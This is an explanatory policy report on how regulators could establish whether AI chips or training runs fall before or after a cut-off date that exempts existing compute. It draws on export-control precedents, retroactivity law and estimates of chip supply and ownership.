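# Verifying whether AI training compute was acquired before or after a regulatory cut-off date

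## What a cut-off date for AI compute does, and what proving a date requires

A cut-off date separates the things a rule covers in full from those it exempts or treats leniently. Lawmakers use one when people have already built, planted or bought what a new rule covers. In AI policy, this means computer chips, the data centres that hold them and the computations that run on them, collectively called "compute". For example, a rule could let a company keep using every AI chip it acquired on or before 30 June without new duties, but require a licence for every chip it acquired later. Lawyers call the older chips "grandfathered"; a plainer term is "exempt compute".

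Someone then has to establish, perhaps years later, when a company acquired a particular chip. The company may stand to gain or lose a lot of money depending on the answer, and a chip bought on 29 June can be identical to one bought on 2 July.

### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a processor built for training and running large AI models. Most are in data centres, and the best known come from the American company Nvidia. Because chips differ in speed, analysts count them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power. A cluster is a set of chips networked so that they can work on one job. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would forbid clusters of more than 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored facilities.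 Two ordinary servers with eight H100s each would just reach that limit. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, according to the paper.

Regulators care most about the training run, the computation that produces a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model). Its size is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) it uses, each roughly one addition or multiplication. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that the most powerful systems of 2024 took about 10²⁵ FLOP to train. FLOP per second, by contrast, measures how fast a chip or data centre can work, regardless of what it is used for.

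A rule can apply to either quantity. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which his successor revoked, used both. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes one trigger for models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP and another for data centres with a theoretical capacity above 10²⁰ FLOP per second. A data centre exactly at the capacity threshold, running at full capacity, would take a million seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the training threshold. A data centre built years before a cut-off date can therefore host a training run that began after it, so a rule has to specify whether the date applies to the data centre or the training run.

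### Why exempt anything, and why set the date in the past

The most obvious reason for an exemption is that the chips are already in circulation. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider requiring new AI chips to carry a tamper-resistant device for proving how their owners use them. They note that even if every new data-centre chip had one from some date on, large quantities of recent chips would still lack it. They hope that owners would send back "some fraction" of these for refitting.

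Exempting existing chips limits what a cut-off date can achieve. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) discusses a public reserve that would buy up new AI chips, then resell them or lease time on them, to control the rate of progress. Such a reserve would slow AI development without reversing it, partly because it would not affect access to existing compute. A cut-off date has the same limitation, because owners of exempt chips can keep using them for whatever the chips could do on that date.

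The choice of date matters because buyers react to it. The longest practical experience with cut-off dates comes from trade in farm and forest products, where companies refuse goods from land cleared after a stated date. The Accountability Framework initiative's *Operational Guidance on Cutoff Dates* (2023), which a coalition of environmental and social groups wrote for such companies, recommends a cut-off no later than the day the policy is published, since a later one gives landowners a reason to clear more forest before it arrives. The same argument applies to chips. Suppose a government announces in January that chips acquired after June will need a licence. For about five months, a chip bought now is worth more than the same chip bought in July because it needs no licence, so anyone with cash and a supplier has a reason to buy early.

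A retroactive cut-off date, one set earlier than the announcement, takes the reward away. Nobody can buy a chip last year. (People can claim to have bought one last year, which is where the trouble starts.)

A cautious regulator might not count on a milder rush just because stockpiled chips lose value with age in a way that cleared land may not. Nvidia's H200 came out in 2024 and is one generation behind the company's newest design, yet Chinese buyers had reportedly ordered more than two million H200s by January 2026, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. Those buyers had little legal access to anything newer, but a cut-off that restricted new chips and spared old ones would put many other buyers in a similar position.

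The forest guidance also advises companies to choose a cut-off date that somebody can monitor. They should name an exact day or month and specify the maps or data that will decide whether clearing happened before or after it. In its worked example, a company has a cut-off of December 2015 and promises to comply by December 2020, so an auditor in the final year would be looking back five years. Satellites were photographing forests throughout that time, but a regulator who picks a past date for chips has to rely on whatever records people happened to keep.

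### Made, acquired, used

People discussing "old" and "new" chips tend to conflate three dates: when the chip was made, when its current holder acquired it, and when it was used for a given training run.

A chip may be acquired months after it is made. IFP reports that in January 2026 Nvidia had an inventory of 700,000 H200s that had not yet reached customers. By early March the company had made roughly 250,000 more, then reportedly halted production while it waited for Beijing to approve imports. A chip from that batch could easily be made before a cut-off and reach its owner well after it.

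Resale further widens the gap between a chip's manufacture date and its acquisition date, because the chip gets a new acquisition date each time it changes hands. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a directory, updated after each resale, that would link each chip's unique identifier to its current owner through a chain of custody (an unbroken record of who has held the chip since it left the factory). No such record covers the chips now in circulation. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) warns that tracking chips owned by foreign companies may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments, because it would require access to company records and perhaps inspections abroad. A manufacture date is the weakest evidence of when a chip was acquired if the chip is old and its owner is new. The rule's drafters would have to decide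 whether an exemption should pass to the new owner.

A developer can train a model without acquiring any chips by renting time on someone else's cluster. For this reason, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) would have large computing providers notify the US government of both the big data centres they own and the big jobs they run for customers. Some proposals apply the date to the training run instead of the hardware. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that companies should be free to use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. This is a rolling date, which moves forward with the calendar, so every model eventually qualifies. The forest guidance rejects rolling dates because they would eventually excuse clearing done today, but the AI Futures Project's proposal is intended to impose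 a delay.

### Earliest and latest possible dates

Evidence rarely shows the exact day on which a company acquired a chip. It usually sets an earliest or latest possible date. A factory record of when the chip was made sets an earliest possible date, because the company cannot have taken delivery before then. If an inspector sees the chip in the company's data centre, the date of the inspection is a latest possible date.

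Call the true date of acquisition *A* and the cut-off date *C*. Each sound item of evidence sets a lower limit on *A*, an upper limit, or both. With several items in hand, the investigator keeps the latest of the lower limits, *E*, and the earliest of the upper limits, *L*, so that *A* lies somewhere between *E* and *L*. If the rule exempts chips acquired on or before the cut-off, only three results are possible:

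- *L* falls on or before *C*: the chip is exempt.
- *E* falls after *C*: the chip is not exempt.
- *E* falls on or before *C*, and *L* after it: the evidence does not decide the matter.

If a chip left the production line in March and an inspector finds it in a company's server hall in September, those two facts, though certain, show only that the company acquired it at some time from March to September. With a cut-off of 30 June, the purchase would have been exempt during nearly four months of that period but not during the remaining two months or more, so the two facts don't show whether it was exempt. The table adds one further record at a time to them.

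| Further record | Limit it sets | Dates still possible | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | March to September | Undecided |
| The chip left Nvidia's warehouse on 20 April | Earliest: 20 April | 20 April to September | Undecided |
| The company's own warehouse received the chip on 12 May | Latest: 12 May | March to 12 May | Exempt |
| A distributor still had the chip in stock, unsold, on 18 July | Earliest: 18 July | 18 July to September | Not exempt |

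The April record is good evidence and narrows the range of possible acquisition dates by weeks, but the range still includes dates before and after 30 June. A record decides the case only if it moves the earliest possible date to after the cut-off or the latest possible date to before it.

The two sides of a dispute therefore need different evidence. A company claiming an exemption must show that the latest possible acquisition date is on or before the cut-off, while a regulator alleging a late purchase must show that the earliest possible date is after it. If one side fails to prove its case, that does not prove the other's. For example, a company's failure to show that it bought a chip in May does not prove that it bought the chip in July. When neither side can prove its case, who should lose depends on which side bears the burden of proof.

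Some kinds of evidence can therefore help only one side. A chip's date of manufacture can disprove a claim to exemption but never prove one. The model alone may be enough to disprove it. Nvidia released the H200 in 2024, so under a cut-off at the end of 2023 no H200 would be exempt, and an inspector would only have to read the label. A dated photograph of a chip in the company's hall can prove the claim if it was taken before the cut-off, but a later photograph doesn't show that the company acquired the chip after the cut-off.

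The rule about manufacture assumes that acquisition means delivery, installation or first use, all of which need a chip that exists. But a buyer can order a chip before it is made, so if the regulation counted the order as acquisition, a chip made after the cut-off could be exempt. For example, if the reports of two million H200s on order and 700,000 in stock were both right, about 1.3 million of the chips on order were not yet in stock, and many of them may not have been made.

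The limits also have to apply to the right event and the right chip. Suppose an inspector sees an empty server hall on 1 July and finds it full in September. The visits set 1 July as the earliest possible date for installation in that hall, but the company may have had the chips in a warehouse since May. Paperwork, in turn, may not identify the chip. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* would have exporters collect records including warehouse receiving reports, which confirm that a shipment arrived and that its quantity matches the manifest. A report that 500 chips arrived on 12 May dates the arrival of those chips, but unless it lists serial numbers, it does not show that the chip in the rack is one of them.

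All of this assumes the records are honest, and Aarne and Petrie point out that governments may be able to press companies under their jurisdiction to falsify theirs. A forged delivery note gives a latest possible date that looks as exact as one from a real note. Records made by somebody outside the company before anyone knew the cut-off deserve more trust, because the people who made them had no reason to favour a date on either side of it.

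### Methods built for other purposes

Researchers have written at length about tracking chips and finding hidden compute, but they have mostly treated the dating of chips against a cut-off in passing. Wasil and colleagues describe ten verification methods, all aimed at detecting unauthorised training runs and unauthorised data centres. Their list includes customs files and bank records, which contain many dates, but they propose using these to spot unexplained surges in imports and suspicious purchases. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, sort the measures in eight proposals for international agreements under three tasks: watching the chips in monitored facilities, tracking new chips into them, and finding undeclared old chips. In their scheme, most existing chips come under control because states declare them on joining.

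If a treaty puts every large cluster under monitoring, as the one Scher and colleagues drafted would, inspectors need to know where the chips are but not when they were bought. The purchase date matters only if the rules are more lenient for chips bought before the cut-off than for those bought after it.

The closest proposals are for chip registries. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) describes one in which owners register their chips and the chips' locations, and every sale requires an update. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that starts at the factory and records serial numbers, ownership history and transfers across borders. If a complete registry were already running on the cut-off date, an official could settle most cases by looking up the chip. If it opened three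 months later, an owner's first entry would show only that they had the chip by the date of that entry, at least three months after the cut-off. The census of existing chips that Aarne and Petrie would compile from chip makers' records would have the same problem if it were taken that late, unless the records also gave delivery dates. A retroactive cut-off has this problem almost by definition, because a regulator who picks a past date to prevent a rush of purchases can no longer count the chips on that date.

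The remaining option is to borrow evidence meant for other purposes, such as the satellite images analysts use to find data centres, the shipping papers export officials use to catch smugglers, and logs designed to show what a chip has computed. Whether these sources can also date an acquisition depends on what they record, and for now they can't cover some chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that the world has 20.2 million frontier AI chips and that hundreds of thousands to millions of them have no known owner. Investigators would have to find the holder of such a chip before they could ask when it was acquired.

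## Choosing the event and the date the rule turns on

Acquiring a chip takes several steps, often months apart, so a cut-off date is ambiguous until the rule names the step that counts. Suppose a company orders servers in January, pays a deposit in February, takes delivery in May, installs them in August and starts training a model on them in October. With a cut-off of 30 June, the chips are exempt if the rule counts the order or the delivery, but not if it counts installation or first use.

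### From contract to released model

The table lists nine candidate events in their usual order.

| Event | Record, and who holds it | How a company could bring the date forward |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Signed order; buyer and seller | Sign early for more chips than it needs |
| Payment | Bank transfer; both sides' banks | Pay a small deposit |
| Export | Export declaration; the sending country's government | Ship early to an affiliate's warehouse abroad |
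| Import | Import declaration; the receiving country's customs office | Bring chips in before there is anywhere to put them |
| Delivery | Receipts; carrier and warehouse | Take the chips and leave them in crates |
| Installation | Job records; the operator and its contractors | Fill the racks before the hall has power |
| First power-on | Device and network logs; mostly the operator | Switch everything on for an hour |
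| Start of training | Job logs; the operator, or the cloud provider if the chips are rented | Start a token run and pause it |
| Release of the model | Announcement and first outside use; almost anyone | Release an unfinished version |

Signing an order early costs little if the buyer can cancel it. Taking delivery early means paying for the chips, and installing them early also requires a building. But records of the later events are less independent. Banks and customs offices, which record payments and imports, usually have no stake in an exemption, whereas the operator keeps most of the power-on and training logs. A company that wanted to falsify the date of its first training run might only have to alter files on its own machines.

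Delivery is a reasonable compromise because the chips have to exist by then and a carrier normally records the handover. A company could still keep delivered chips in storage for two years, so a regulator worried about stockpiling may prefer installation.

The event a rule depends on may never happen, or may not be recorded accurately. A Huawei processor made and installed in China leaves no customs record, and a smuggled Nvidia chip may leave a false one or none. A rule based on release would miss a developer's best model if the developer kept it for internal use.

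The order date is the weakest choice, as Chinese orders for H200s show. With a cut-off of 31 December 2025, a rule based on order dates would have exempted at least 1.3 million chips that Nvidia did not have in stock, about two-thirds of the two million on order. According to BNN Bloomberg's *Nvidia sounds out TSMC on new H200 chip order* (2025), Nvidia had asked its manufacturer, TSMC, to make more, and work was expected to start in the second quarter of 2026. SiliconANGLE (2025) gave the second half of the year. If IFP's production figures are also right, over a million of the exempted chips had still not been made by early March.

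The buyers also had no assurance of getting the chips. SiliconANGLE noted that Chinese regulators had reportedly not approved the imports, and the US government did not publish its licensing policy for such exports, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), until 15 January. Contracts to rent chips can be just as provisional. According to ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, Oracle cancelled a reported five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent in November 2026 after US officials expressed concern.

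An earlier episode shows how much money can depend on the choice. The *Financial Times* reported in August 2023 that Baidu, ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips, about $1 billion for delivery that year and the rest for 2024. In October the United States restricted the main model involved, the A800. Because the restriction applied to exports, the 2024 deliveries needed licences. If it had exempted existing orders, all $5 billion of chips would have been delivered.

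### How existing rules choose

US export controls generally go by the shipment date. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs them, often adds a savings clause, which exempts goods already moving when a rule takes effect. Akin Gump's *Commerce Issues Corrections Rule* (2024) describes a typical clause, which covered goods that were on a dock for loading, aboard a carrier or on their way to a port on 4 April 2024 "pursuant to actual orders". An order for chips still in production therefore did not qualify, nor did a shipment with no buyer.

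BIS has also used the start of production to decide whether a rule applies. In May 2020 it extended its controls to chips that foreign factories made to Huawei's designs, but exempted chips already in production on 15 May if they shipped within 120 days. Without the shipping deadline, a factory could have started a huge batch of wafers on 14 May and kept the exemption however long they took to finish.

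The most recent American example is *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, an interim final rule (one that binds at once, while the agency still takes comments). BIS (2026) announced it on 15 November 2026, and it took effect on 19 November. Chinese companies that could not lawfully buy the best American chips had been renting time on them in other countries, especially in Southeast Asia. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if it knows the site provides, or will provide, computing power above a threshold to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure BIS derives from a chip's peak speed. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) equates this to 758 H100s.

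The rule treats three groups of existing chips differently:

- **Chips in transit.** Shipments en route on 19 November could proceed under the old rules if they arrived within 30 days, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. The last day was therefore 19 December.
- **Chips already serving the restricted companies.** A data centre that was providing "significant" computing power to them before publication has 90 days to get a licence if it wants to continue. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) counts the 90 days from publication, which makes the deadline 17 February 2027.
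- **Other installed chips.** These get no exemption for age. If an operator starts renting them to a restricted company above the threshold, BIS treats the change of use as a new transfer that needs permission. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that this applies to chips already in the building.

An operator that bought 1,000 H100s in 2023 would thus need permission to rent them all to a Chinese company in January 2027, and the purchase date would not matter. The service is the event that counts for the 90-day window, so an operator would need customer contracts and usage records from before 19 November, not invoices for the chips.

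Even then the answer may be unclear. WilmerHale notes that the rule does not define "significant" for existing providers, though BIS seems to have the 12 million threshold in mind. Suppose an operator was renting 500 H100s to a Chinese company on 18 November and raised this to 1,000 the following week. On that reading it was below the threshold at publication and cannot use the window, but if "significant" means something smaller, it can. The rule's text and preamble also conflict over systems used only to recommend products or content. The text excludes them from the licence requirement if the supplier files a report, while Katten found a passage in the preamble that would let their operators continue for only 90 days without a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that existing providers who don't get a licence "face future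 export restrictions". This is a serious threat to a company that needs new chips every year, but it is different from an order to switch off the chips it already has.

BIS had been more lenient in separate guidance that year about chips for Chinese-owned companies abroad. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) reports that, "until further notice", the guidance did not require legitimate data-centre operators to stop using, storing or servicing their chips. These operators therefore do not have to prove when each chip arrived, but the exemption is not permanent.

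A rule that exempts existing chips also needs to cover their replacement when they break. One precedent is a ban on federal purchases of products containing certain Chinese-made semiconductors. Federal Register's *Federal Acquisition Regulation Prohibition on Certain Semiconductor Products and Services* (2026) exempts the use of covered parts in equipment that agencies acquired before 23 December 2027, including spare and replacement parts throughout the equipment's life. Even a part made in 2030 can therefore be exempt if it goes into a machine acquired before the cut-off. Applied to AI clusters, the same wording might let an owner gradually replace old chips with much faster ones under the guise of repairs. A drafter could prevent this by requiring replacements to be the same model or have the same computing power.

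The European Union's AI Act uses the date a model is placed on the EU market, which means first made available there. It doesn't matter when the developer bought its chips or trained the model. Under Article 111, a company that placed a general-purpose AI model on the market before 2 August 2025 has until 2 August 2027 to meet the Act's duties for such models. The duties applied at once to models released later. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, so the model doesn't qualify for the two extra years, although OpenAI must have done most of the training before the cut-off.

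A model's release is public and easy to date, but developers keep changing their models afterwards. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines treat a provider's further work on a model after its main pre-training run as part of the same model's life. A company could therefore argue that a greatly improved 2026 version of a model released in 2025 keeps the 2025 date.

Data-centre moratoria have to deal with projects that are years old before construction starts. Some governments avoid having to date them. In February 2022 the Dutch government stopped municipalities for nine months from approving new data centres of more than ten hectares and at least 70 megawatts, but it exempted two places where it was willing to have them, so a project's location was enough to determine its status.

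In the United States, if a local moratorium does not define which projects had "begun", the answer may depend on the state's law of vested rights, which protects a developer who has gone far enough under the old rules. The threshold varies by state. In Washington State, filing a complete application for a building permit is generally sufficient. California requires a permit and substantial work done in reliance on it. The developer Avco lost a 1976 case there because it had no building permits, even though it had spent more than $2 million preparing land for housing before a new coastal law took effect in February 1973.

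US tax law shows how developers can stage purchases to meet a deadline. Wind and solar projects could qualify for certain tax credits if they began construction by a set date, and for years a developer could "begin" by incurring 5% of the project's cost. Buying some equipment and storing it in a warehouse was often enough. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Treasury to prevent "artificial acceleration", and the tax authority then withdrew the 5% test for wind and all but small solar projects, which had to begin physical work instead. A rule that treated a 5% deposit on a cluster as the start of its construction would encourage the same staging.

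### Announcing a date in advance

US controls on AI hardware have given companies very different amounts of notice. Mondaq's *US Government Revises Comprehensive Export Controls On Semiconductors And Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) reports that BIS issued new chip controls on 17 October 2023. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) set 17 November as their effective date, but six days after issuing them, the government told Nvidia that the requirements for its main AI chips applied immediately. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), published on 5 December, gave companies 26 days, until 31 December, to comply with controls on high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, while the remote-access rule gave them four days.

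The AI Diffusion Rule gave the longest notice. The Biden administration published this worldwide licensing scheme on 15 January 2025, and exporters had until 15 May to comply with most of it, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. In May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so anyone who had bought early to beat the deadline had not needed to.

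Buyers have more time than the official notice period, because they also react to rumours. In August 2024, months before the controls appeared, Reuters reported that Huawei, Baidu and other Chinese companies were stockpiling high-bandwidth memory, and that China had provided about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of the year. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, estimated in April 2025 that about 13 million stacks of it had reached China before the controls, enough for 1.6 million of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors. It also estimated that Huawei had obtained 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC, largely through another company.

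Stockpiled dies and memory complicate the choice of event, since the parts of a chip can be older than the chip. Huawei could assemble a processor in 2026 from a die and memory made in 2024. Under a cut-off at the end of 2024, that processor would be exempt if the rule used the date the die was made, but not if it used the date of final assembly.

A large stock of chips bought before a control does not show that the buyer was stockpiling. High-Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind the AI company DeepSeek, built a cluster of about 10,000 Nvidia A100s before the United States restricted that chip in 2022, and may simply have wanted the computing power. The same uncertainty applies to Southeast Asia in 2026. ChinaTalk, using data from the research group Epoch, counts about 700,000 H100-equivalents of capacity added between January and October at sites in Johor and Batam with probable Chinese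 tenants. Lawyers described the November rule as "long-awaited", so some of the tenants may have hurried to add capacity before it. But demand for AI computing was growing quickly everywhere, and the total doesn't show how much capacity was added for each reason.

How much harm a rush of buying can do depends on which event the rule uses. If the event is delivery, the only exempt chips buyers can add are those manufacturers have in stock when the rule is announced and those they make before the cut-off. With a stock of 700,000, as Nvidia had of H200s at the end of 2025, and an assumed production of 100,000 a month, four months' notice would allow at most 1.1 million extra exempt chips. Four days' notice would allow little more than 700,000, and in practice fewer, because carriers could not deliver them all in that time. If an order is enough, stock and production do not limit the number of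 exempt chips. A regulator who has to give long notice therefore has more reason to choose delivery or installation as the event.

### Setting the date in the past

A retroactive cut-off prevents a rush to buy chips but depends on old records, so a regulator could compromise by using the day the rule is announced. British governments often close tax loopholes this way, applying the change from the day a minister announces it even though Parliament passes the law months later. The regulator could also order companies that day to preserve their records and report what chips they hold. This date would still miss buyers who guessed what was coming and bought early, and an earlier date would catch more of them.

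The fairness objection is that companies spent large sums under the rules of the time and could not have known that a later purchase would be worth less than an earlier one. Its legal weight depends on what the rule does to them. Fining a company for chips it lawfully bought two years ago punishes past conduct. Requiring a licence from next year to keep operating those chips changes only what the owner may do in future, even if the requirement depends on the purchase date. German constitutional law treats these as "true" and "apparent" retroactivity, and is far stricter about the first.

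American courts draw a similar line. The US Constitution forbids retroactive criminal punishment, but the Supreme Court has given Congress considerable freedom to pass retroactive economic laws. In *United States v. Carlton* (1994), an executor had bought shares in December 1986 to claim a new tax deduction. A year later, Congress withdrew the deduction for such purchases with effect from 1986. The Court upheld the change, partly because it reached back only a short time. Under *Bowen v. Georgetown University Hospital* (1988), however, agencies cannot make retroactive rules unless Congress has expressly given them the power, so a past cut-off that adds liability for old purchases would be safer in a statute than in a regulation.

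The Court of Justice of the European Union generally does not allow a measure to take effect before its publication. It makes an exception where the measure's purpose requires it and the measure respects people's legitimate expectations. A government would cite a purpose such as preventing a rush of purchases. Treaties are normally not retroactive either, but states can agree otherwise.

The remote-access rule has already started an argument of this kind over a 2023 control on exports "for an entity" based in China or Macau. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) quotes the new rule's preamble, in which BIS states that the older control "is not, and has never been" limited to shipments whose recipient or end user is such an entity. BIS says the control also covers shipments on an entity's behalf, including those to a data centre where that entity rents more than half of the computing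 power. It advises companies that broke this requirement to report themselves. If BIS is right, the date that matters for these shipments is in November 2023, although most of the industry first heard of this requirement three years later.

*BIS Buys a New Toaster* calls this retroactive. It points out that the 2023 text did not expressly mention rented computing, and that companies built data centres on the understanding that renting was lawful. Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) cites a 2009 advisory opinion, which BIS reaffirmed in 2014, that providing computing capacity over a network fell outside the export rules. BIS could answer that the opinion concerned the service, while the 2023 control concerns the shipment of chips, so sending a chip abroad for a particular tenant is an export even if renting it out is not. But a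 company could hardly have been expected to work this out in 2023, and a court may be reluctant to punish one that didn't. WilmerHale raises a further doubt about the new controls, which is that BIS had supported a bill to give it authority over remote access and Congress never passed it.

Governments usually answer the fairness objection by giving owners notice, time or money. A public warning that future rules may treat purchases made after the warning differently makes it harder for later buyers to claim surprise, though it may also set off a smaller rush to buy. A transition period, such as the EU's two years or the 90 days for existing data centres, gives owners time to adapt, but it only partly answers the objection of someone who has just paid for a cluster meant to run for five years.

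Compensation is the most direct answer to the complaint, and the most expensive. At the 2025 price given in Scher and colleagues, about $31,000 for an H100, buying back 100,000 of them would cost a government about $3.1 billion. US law may not require the government to pay if owners keep some use of their property. In *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), traders challenged a ban on selling eagle feathers and other bird parts that people had lawfully obtained before the birds were protected. The Supreme Court found that the government owed the traders nothing, since they could still keep the objects, give them away or charge people to see them. The government had included old feathers in the ban because nobody could reliably tell them from new ones.

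## Counting the chips that existed on the cut-off date

A government that exempts old chips needs to know roughly how many there were on the cut-off date and who had them. This count, the baseline, limits how many chips owners can pass off as old. If Nvidia had delivered 52,000 H200s to a company by a 30 June cut-off and the company later claims exemptions for 60,000, it has to explain where it got the other 8,000.

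A regulator can build a baseline by ordering holders to declare their chips. It can also work from the supply side, starting with the number of chips manufacturers made:

unexplained chips = chips produced − chips destroyed − chips traced to known owners

Chip owners know what they have but may have a reason to lie about it. An owner gains by declaring too few chips if a treaty puts every declared chip under inspection, and by declaring too many if a rule exempts old chips. In the second case, the owner might include chips that will arrive next month. A regulator with a good account of chip supply would see fewer chips declared than produced under the treaty, and might see more declared than had been made under the exemption.

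Overclaiming is harder to spot because some old chips go missing. Suppose manufacturers delivered a million chips of one model before the cut-off, and smugglers took 50,000 of them abroad, where nobody declares them. Other owners could then claim that 50,000 chips they bought later were old ones, and the declared total would still be a million. To catch them, the regulator would have to match each claimed chip to the serial number of a chip that the manufacturer had shipped by the cut-off.

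### From wafers to owners

Chips can be counted from the supply side because so few companies make them. Koopmanschap and Barten note that TSMC makes almost all advanced logic chips and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory, while only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make high-bandwidth memory. The output of each stage of production sets an upper limit on the number of finished chips.

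In a simplified example, TSMC uses 10,000 standard silicon wafers to make H100s. Each wafer has room for about 60 H100 dies, so the total is at most about 600,000. If 80% of the dies work, TSMC has 480,000 good ones, and if 70% work it has 420,000, so an outsider who knows the number of wafers but not the failure rate could easily be wrong by 60,000 chips. Each H100 also needs five stacks of memory, so 2.2 million stacks would limit TSMC to 440,000 H100s, however many good dies it had. If its packaging lines could handle only 400,000, that would be the limit.

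An investigator should therefore look for the scarcest input to AI chip production. In 2025 the bottlenecks were packaging and memory, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Stockpiled parts, such as Huawei's estimated 2.9 million dies from TSMC, loosen these limits. Epoch AI estimates in its quarterly sales table that in 2024 and 2025 Huawei sold about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one processor die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which have two. Those chips needed 1.9 million dies. The other million might have been defective, might have gone into chips sold before 2024, or might still be in a warehouse. Huawei also gets dies from a Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, so the surplus could be larger.

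The next step is to estimate how many chips were sold. Nvidia regularly publishes its revenue but only occasionally says how many chips it has shipped, so Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales starts from revenue, which for computing products was $102.3 billion in the fiscal year that ended in January 2025. Epoch AI splits the revenue among chip models using Nvidia's comments to investors, then divides each model's share by its estimated price. If that price is 10% too high, the chip count is about 9% too low.

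Company accounts also use fiscal quarters, which may not end on the cut-off date. One of Nvidia's quarters ended on 26 October 2025 and the next ran until late January, so a cut-off on 31 December would fall about two-thirds of the way through a quarter. Epoch AI converts quarterly sales to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were steady throughout each fiscal quarter. This is reasonable for studying trends, but if Nvidia had shipped an unusually large batch in January, the method would count part of it as sold before the New Year. Nvidia's own shipping records would avoid this error.

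The last step is to work out who bought the chips, which Epoch AI's *Methodology* does mostly from indirect evidence. Nvidia has said that the largest cloud and internet companies, known as hyperscalers, account for roughly half of its data-centre revenue, and analysts have estimated each company's share. Epoch AI compares those shares with the companies' capital spending, which covers buildings and equipment. Analysts estimated that Meta accounted for about 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024. If that figure had stayed the same in 2025, Nvidia hardware would have made up a shrinking share of Meta's capital spending while Meta was expanding its AI operations, so Epoch AI raised its 2025 estimate to about 13%.

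Large buyers also pay less per chip. If hyperscalers make up a fraction *h* of the market and get a discount *d*, each dollar they spend buys (1 − *hd*) / (1 − *d*) times as many chips as the average dollar spent in the market. With *h* at 50% and *d* at 10%, this ratio is about 1.06. Epoch AI therefore adjusts the hyperscalers' chip counts upwards by a few percent.

CoreWeave rents out AI chips, and the best evidence of how many it has is its power capacity. It disclosed that it added 197,000 chips and 290 megawatts of capacity in 2024, or 1,472 watts per chip. In 2025 it published its power capacity every quarter but not its chip count, so Epoch AI estimated the count from the capacity, allowing for the higher power consumption of newer chips.

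### The stock at the end of 2025

Koopmanschap and Barten took their total of 20.2 million chips from Epoch AI's data. Epoch AI traces 15.7 million of these to the companies that own them. Of the remaining 4.5 million, 1.12 million are attributed to China and 3.36 million belong to everyone else, including unidentified owners.

The figures given as chip counts are almost certainly in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* calculates these by dividing a chip's peak 8-bit operations per second by the H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. An H20, the weakened model Nvidia designed for China, counts as about 0.15 of an H100, and a B200 as about 2.5. In Epoch AI's quarterly table, Huawei's chips and Nvidia's China-only models add up to about 3 million physical chips but only 1.09 million H100-equivalents, so the 1.12 million attributed to China must be a measure of computing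 power. The two units are easy to confuse because their worldwide totals are similar. The same table, with the last quarter of 2025 incomplete, adds up to 20.7 million chips and 18.1 million H100-equivalents.

A company with 100,000 H100-equivalents might own 100,000 H100s, about 40,000 B200s or nearly 670,000 H20s. Inspectors therefore need a baseline that lists chips by model as well as their combined computing power.

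The table breaks down the 20.2 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI estimates that five hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would be about 14.3 million. Adding its figures for CoreWeave and Elon Musk's xAI gives 15.7 million, the amount Koopmanschap and Barten treat as traced.

| Owner | H100-equivalents | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle | 14.3 million | Chip makers' revenue, analysts' estimates, capital spending |
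| CoreWeave | 0.85 million | Published chip counts and power capacity |
| xAI | 0.55 million | Capacity running at its two main sites |
| Chinese companies, through official sales | 1.12 million | Sales of China-only models, Huawei's output |
| Everyone else | 3.36 million | None; this is the remainder |

Google alone had around 5 million, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026).

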